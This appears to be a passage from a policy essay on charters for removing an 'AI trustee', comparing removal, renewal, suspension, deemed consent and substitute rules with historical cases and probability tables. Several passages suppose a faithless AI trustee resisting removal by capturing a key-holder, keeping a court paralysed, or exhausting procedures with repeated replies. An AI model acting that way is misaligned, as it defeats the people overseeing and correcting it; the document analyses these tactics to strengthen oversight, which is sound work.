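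Using a different AI system for each body helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Like Knight and Leveson's programmers, AI systems with no common owner can still fail on the same questions. Key-holders need people who can check an AI system's conclusions against the original records, and at least one body should reach a provisional view before it consults any AI.

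### How to test a list of key-holders

A designer can start by choosing an outside actor and counting the bodies it can influence through appointments, money, threats or information. The following list is an example for a hypothetical 3-of-5 rule.

| Key-holder | Government X's influence | The trustee's influence |
|---|---|---|
| International court | Chooses most of the judges | None |
| Northern states | Leads the bloc | None |
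| Southern states | None | Sells them cheap access to AI |
| Citizens' panel | None | Supplies the AI that summarises the evidence |
| Science council | Pays its budget | Gives its members research grants |

On paper, an outsider would have to capture three bodies to force a removal, and the trustee would have to capture three to prevent one. In this example, Government X already has influence over three and might be able to force a removal by itself, while the trustee has influence over a different set of three and might be able to prevent it. Giving the science council a permanent endowment and banning its members from taking the trustee's grants would leave X and the trustee with influence over two bodies each. Replacing the science council with a sixth government from X's alliance would still leave X with influence over three, however different the new body looked.

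The count should include people who control a body indirectly, such as whoever recruits a panel or decides when a court's vacant seats are filled. The designer should repeat it, since elections and new contracts change who influences whom. The designer should also record how quickly each actor could use its influence and whether the body could survive refusing that actor's demands. A government that pays 5% of a court's budget is less dangerous than one that pays 60%, unless the smaller payer can also bar the judges from its banks.

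As a separate check for shared information, the designer can ask which bodies would change their decisions if a given witness, document, laboratory or AI system turned out to be wrong, and repeat this for each important source. If one forged log would reverse four of five decisions, those four bodies protect against that forgery little better than one would. The charter could then require a second source for any finding that several bodies rely on.

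Neither check would have caught the shared errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because the programmers had no common master and the specification was sound. The only way to find such errors is to compare decisions. The key-holders could separately judge forty short invented cases with known answers. Some cases would contain forged evidence or a misleading technical report. If two bodies each err one time in ten and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on an average of 0.4 cases per exercise. Four or more shared errors would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand exercises, so that result would be strong evidence of a common weakness. The designer could then change one body's training, advisers or method of working and test it again on new cases.

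## How can deadlock be broken without making removal easy?

The simplest way to break deadlock is to lower the threshold for removal, but that also makes it easier to remove a faithful trustee. A charter can instead change what happens when the key-holders fail to agree, and who controls the AI system in the meantime.

### Who benefits from silence?

Under a removal rule, the trustee stays until enough bodies vote against it. Under a renewal rule, the trustee's term ends on a fixed date unless enough bodies vote to extend it. If every body votes, renewal by r of n votes is the same as removal by n − r + 1, because the trustee fails to get r votes when at least n − r + 1 bodies vote no. With three bodies, a 2-of-3 renewal rule is the same as a 2-of-3 removal rule, and a 3-of-3 renewal rule lets any one body dismiss the trustee.

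A body that does not vote helps the trustee under a removal rule but hurts it under a renewal rule. Suppose one of three bodies has too many empty seats to act, as happened to Taiwan's Constitutional Court. As in the earlier examples, each of the other two backs removing a bad trustee with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.1.

Under 2-of-3 removal, both working bodies must vote to remove the trustee. A bad trustee leaves with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a good one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Under 2-of-3 renewal, both must vote to keep the trustee. A bad trustee stays with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it leaves with probability 0.96. A good one stays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it leaves with probability 0.19.

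| Situation | Chance that a bad trustee leaves | Chance that a good trustee leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Either rule, all three bodies vote | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| 2-of-3 removal, one body paralysed | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 2-of-3 renewal, one body paralysed | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 2-of-3 removal, two bodies paralysed | 0 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 renewal, two bodies paralysed | 1 | 1 |

If one trustee in ten is bad and one body is paralysed, the renewal rule prevents 32 wrongful retentions per 1,000 trustees but removes 162 more good trustees. It is better only if a wrongful retention does at least five times as much harm as a wrongful removal. That threshold could be higher, because every trustee faces a renewal vote, including those nobody has accused, so a smaller share of them is likely to be bad. But honest bodies would probably refuse a good trustee less often when there is no accusation to mislead them, which would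 lower the threshold.

The UN Security Council reversed a default in this way in 2015, when it lifted sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. Because Russia or China could have vetoed any later attempt to restore the sanctions, the Council agreed that if a party to the deal complained of serious violations, they would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could then only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned in September. The new default prevented a veto from protecting Iran, but it could not make Iran, Russia and China comply, and all three refused to accept the result as valid.

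### Fixed terms

A fixed term limits how long a deadlock can last and ends the trustee's service without anyone having to prove misconduct. The United Nations Secretary-General serves five years, and a second term needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. In 1996 fourteen of the fifteen members supported a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, but the United States vetoed it, and he had to leave when his first term ended.

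An officeholder who hopes for renewal has a reason to please whoever can refuse it, much as the Comptroller General did in *Bowsher*. A single term without renewal removes that pressure, but it also means a bad trustee faces no vote before the term ends.

People also find ways to extend a term. In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General. The General Assembly avoided the veto by extending his existing term for three years. The Soviet government refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952. A charter for an AI trustee should state that only the renewal procedure can lengthen a term.

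### Suspending quickly and confirming slowly

A suspension takes away the trustee's powers while the key-holders examine the evidence. It is easier to undo than a removal, so it can safely require fewer keys, as it does in South Korea.

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution uses the same idea for a president who cannot do the job and cannot or will not admit it. *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Neale, 2018) explains the procedure to members of Congress.

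| Stage | What happens | Who then holds the president's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The vice-president and a majority of the Cabinet (at least 8 of 15) declare the president unable to serve | The vice-president, at once |
| Reply | The president declares that there is no inability | The vice-president, for up to four days |
| Challenge | The vice-president and a Cabinet majority repeat their claim within those four days | The vice-president, while Congress considers the matter |
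| Confirmation | Two thirds of the members voting in each house agree within 21 days | The vice-president |
| No confirmation | The vote falls short, or Congress lets the 21 days pass | The president |

If the vice-president and Cabinet don't challenge the president's reply within four days, the president returns to power without a vote in Congress. If they do challenge it, Congress has two days to assemble if it is not in session, and then 21 days to decide. A president who replies immediately can therefore lose power for at most 27 days (4 + 2 + 21) without the consent of Congress.

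If Congress does not decide by the deadline, the president returns to power, so deadlock cannot make the suspension permanent. Richard Poff, a congressman who helped write the amendment, thought members might prefer to let the deadline pass, since this would support the president without publicly rebuking the vice-president.

Confirmation is harder than impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House. Even after it, the president keeps the title and can declare the inability over as often as he likes, so Congress may have to vote again. These obstacles make sense for a procedure that can take away a president's powers without a trial. But an accused AI trustee could exhaust the key-holders by replying repeatedly, so a charter should require new evidence before a second reply.

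The vice-president can block the 25th Amendment procedure. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) points out that Congress cannot start the procedure alone. Congress could pass a law giving the Cabinet's role to another body, and The Democratic Coalition's *Tell Congress* asks supporters to back Representative Jamie Raskin's bill to create one. But the president could veto the bill, and the new body would still need the vice-president's agreement.

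Nobody has used Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. When a gunman wounded Ronald Reagan in 1981, his advisers discussed using it while he was under anaesthetic, but dropped the idea once doctors expected him to recover. Vice-President George H. W. Bush was away in Texas. The drafters had intended the section for cases like an unconscious president, so a suspension rule can fail even when the facts are clear. This may be partly because the vice-president stands to gain. Neale cites Joel Goldstein's argument that vice-presidents tend to be too timid because they fear looking disloyal. A trustee's deputy might hesitate for the same reason, and a more ruthless deputy might be too eager, so suspension should not require the deputy's consent.

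A suspension that is easy to impose can become a punishment. In August 2024 South Korea's Assembly impeached Lee Jin-sook two days after she became head of the broadcasting regulator. She was suspended for 174 days, until the Constitutional Court split 4–4 and she returned to work. Someone who only wanted to stop an AI trustee's next decision might be satisfied with a temporary suspension like this. A suspension should therefore expire after a fixed period, and the same charge should not justify a second one.

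### Limiting what a trustee can do

A charter can also leave the trustee in office but with fewer powers while a case is pending. Delaware's Court of Chancery often does this when two groups both claim to be a company's rightful directors, limiting the company to ordinary business until the court decides who is in charge.

For an AI trustee, ordinary business might include running existing services and repairing security flaws. The trustee would need approval from an independent monitor to train a more capable model, move model weights or change who has access to them. These limits stop the trustee from using a delay to make itself harder to remove, and they do less harm than suspension if the charge is false.

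A hostile rival could still bring a weak charge just to stop the trustee from training its next model. The limits should therefore begin only when at least one key-holder finds enough evidence to justify a full hearing. If a trustee is doing serious damage with existing services, however, only suspension is enough.

### Deadlines and deemed consent

A deadline is useful only if something happens when a body misses it. The US Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back. If he does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, when it fails. A rule can therefore treat silence as either consent or refusal.

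Treating a silent body as having agreed to a removal is called *deemed consent*. Its effect depends heavily on the threshold. If one of three bodies is silent under a 2-of-3 rule, either of the others can remove the trustee alone. The chance of removal is 0.96 for a bad trustee and 0.19 for a good one, the same as under 2-of-3 renewal. Under a 3-of-3 rule, both of the others must still agree, so the chances are 0.64 and 0.01. Without deemed consent, one silent body would make removal impossible under the 3-of-3 rule.

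Treating silence as consent therefore suits a high threshold much better than a low one. It also lets an outsider obtain a body's consent by preventing it from meeting. A body that has met and explained why it needs more time should get one short extension, and silence should count as consent only if the trustee's accusers did not cause it.

### Substitutes for missing bodies

When a body cannot vote, a substitute can vote in its place. After the Second World War, the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent certain disputes to commissions of three. Each side would appoint one member, and the UN Secretary-General could appoint the third if the two sides failed to agree on one. When the Western powers accused the three countries of violating human rights, the three governments refused to appoint anyone. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1950 that the Secretary-General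 could not appoint the third member when one side had appointed no one, so the commissions never met. Many arbitration rules now let an outside authority choose an arbitrator for a party that fails to appoint one.

The substitute can have conflicts of its own. When Congress debated the Twenty-fifth Amendment, a House committee said that the acting head of a department could vote if its Cabinet seat was vacant. Some senators questioned this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*. A president who feared a declaration might be able to dismiss hostile secretaries and have more loyal acting heads vote instead. Nobody can stand in for a missing vice-president, so the president cannot be suspended under Section 4 while that office is empty. The Congressional Research Service lists this gap among the amendment's unresolved problems.

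A charter for an AI trustee could name each substitute before any case begins, perhaps a panel of retired judges to replace the court and a reserve list for the citizens' panel. If the substitutes were as independent and accurate as the bodies they replaced, the 2-of-3 probabilities would return to 0.896 and 0.028. An outside official should decide when a body has stopped working, since neither the accusers nor the trustee would be neutral.

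### Should the threshold change over time?

Emergency powers raise a similar problem, since a government may need to act before it can win broad agreement but should not keep the powers indefinitely. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a twelve-day state of emergency, and repeated renewals extended it to about two years.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to prevent this. The president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend them for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would require 60%, then 70%, then 80% of the vote. As the danger passed and opposition grew, a minority could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

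South Africa's constitution contains a shorter version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months, and later extensions need 60%. But during the Covid-19 pandemic the government relied on an ordinary disaster law, under which a minister renewed the restrictions every month for two years without a vote in parliament. An AI company could avoid a charter's rising thresholds in the same way if it could lock a trustee out under a general security policy.

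Ackerman's idea suits suspending an AI trustee. Two of three bodies might be able to suspend the trustee, but all three would have to agree to extend the suspension. The accusers would then have to persuade the third body or let the trustee return.

The opposite approach, lowering the removal threshold when a deadlock continues, is less promising. In 1996, Pope John Paul II let the cardinals decide, after more than thirty failed ballots, to elect a pope by absolute majority instead of the usual two thirds. But a majority that expected the threshold to fall had no reason to compromise, because it could wait. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007. Similarly, if a 3-of-3 removal rule became 2-of-3 after six months, two determined bodies could remove a trustee without the third's agreement by waiting six months.

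### Naming the successor first

Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a replacement, a procedure called the *constructive vote of no confidence*. Under the previous constitution, parties unable to govern together could still bring down a government. Now a majority of all members must elect the new chancellor, and the vote must take place at least 48 hours after the motion.

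Germany's rule that parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor has led to a removal once at national level. In October 1982, 256 members of the West German parliament voted to replace Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl, seven more than needed. In 1972, Rainer Barzel had fallen two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, after East Germany's secret police bribed at least one opposition member, and probably two, to withhold their votes. Requiring agreement on a successor guarantees that somebody will be in charge, but it does not make members harder to bribe.

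Requiring the bodies to agree on a successor before they remove a trustee can protect a trustee whom everyone wants to remove. If bodies that agree on a removal can agree on a successor only half the time, the chance of removing a bad trustee under a 2-of-3 rule falls from 0.896 to 0.448. Letting the accusers choose the successor also gives them more reason to remove a trustee wrongfully. A list of successors that all the key-holders approved before any accusation would avoid both problems. The list needs several names, because a trustee could discredit or hire a single candidate.

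### How fast does a removal need to be?

How long a removal takes matters more if the trustee's system is becoming more capable. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026.

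The last column of this table shows how much the time horizon would grow during removals of different lengths if that pace continued.

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4, longest suspension without the consent of Congress | 27 days | 1.2 times |
| Recall of ICANN's board, usual maximum | 70 days | 1.6 times |
| Removal of President Yoon after impeachment | 111 days | 2 times |
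| Median conviction after a US impeachment | About 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Removal of the criminal court's prosecutor, from the start of his leave | About 14 months | 15 times |

The pace seems to describe METR's data fairly reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although the time horizons were much less certain. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the six-month figure between 2.9 and 3.6 times.

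A longer time horizon does not make a trustee proportionally more dangerous. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, and a trustee's own system improves only if someone trains or installs a better model. Limits on the trustee's powers could prevent such upgrades during a case, which would make a six-month hearing much less risky. But rivals' systems would keep improving, so a long freeze on upgrades would leave a faithful trustee far behind and give its rivals a reason to accuse it.

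Fast removal is also less accurate, because a trial as short as President Lugo's in Paraguay leaves little time to test the charges. The better response to fast progress is probably to suspend or limit the trustee within days and then allow a few months for a proper hearing. Terms should also be short, because at METR's rate the time horizon would grow about tenfold during a one-year term and about a hundredfold during a two-year term.

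### A complete design, as an illustration

The following charter illustrates how several of these remedies could be combined. Its numbers are examples. A court, a group of states and a citizens' panel each hold one key.

- Any two of the three can suspend the trustee for 60 days, once in each term. A caretaker from an approved list runs the system with limited powers.
- All three must agree to remove the trustee before the term ends.
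- Each term lasts one year, and the trustee needs two of the three votes to renew it. Silence counts as a refusal.

The table uses the same accuracy for honest bodies as before and treats each vote separately.

| Situation | Suspended | Removed during the term | Not renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good trustee, all bodies honest | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Good trustee, outsider controls one body | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
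| Good trustee, court paralysed | 0.01 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Bad trustee, all bodies honest | 0.896 | 0.512 | 0.896 |
| Bad trustee controls one body | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Bad trustee, court paralysed | 0.64 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose first that a hostile government attacks a faithful trustee and captures the citizens' panel. The government can still suspend the trustee only if the court or the states mistakenly agree, and can remove it only if both do. If the government also captures the states' key, it can suspend the trustee at will and refuse the next renewal, so the 3-of-3 removal rule protects the trustee for less than a year.

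Short terms also make it more likely that a faithful trustee will lose office through an honest mistake. A faithful trustee has a 2.8% chance of losing each renewal vote, and about a 13% chance of losing at least one of five if the mistakes are independent. A good list of successors would reduce the harm.

Now suppose a faithless trustee controls the states' key. Nobody can remove it during the term. The court and the panel suspend it with probability 0.64, but if they do so in the third month, it returns in the fifth with about seven months left. METR's time horizon would almost quadruple in that time. A better charter would keep the limits on the trustee's powers until the renewal vote.

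At that vote, the trustee needs the vote of only one of the two honest bodies, so it has a 36% chance of surviving. If the bodies reconsidered independently each year, its chance of surviving three renewals would be about 5%. If they repeated their first decision, that chance would stay at 36%. Each renewal vote therefore needs a new investigation that includes anything the trustee did after returning from suspension.

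A paralysed court protects every trustee from removal until the end of the term, but it also makes their renewal harder. Someone who wanted a faithful trustee out could block judges' appointments shortly before the renewal vote, which would raise their chance of success from 0.028 to 0.19. A bad trustee would want to keep the court from sitting during the term and get it working again before the vote.

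Naming a substitute court in advance would remove most of the advantage of both tactics. If the substitute could not sit either, then under deemed consent the states and the panel would remove a bad trustee during the term with probability 0.64, and a good one with probability only 0.01. Deemed consent should not apply to suspension, because either remaining body could then suspend the trustee on its own.

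If two bodies were paralysed, no trustee could win renewal, and a caretaker would take over when the term ended. The caretaker would then have a reason to keep the bodies from recovering. To prevent this, the charter should require that the next person on the approved list take over as caretaker every 60 days, and that the limits on caretakers' powers stay in place until two key-holders can choose a new trustee.
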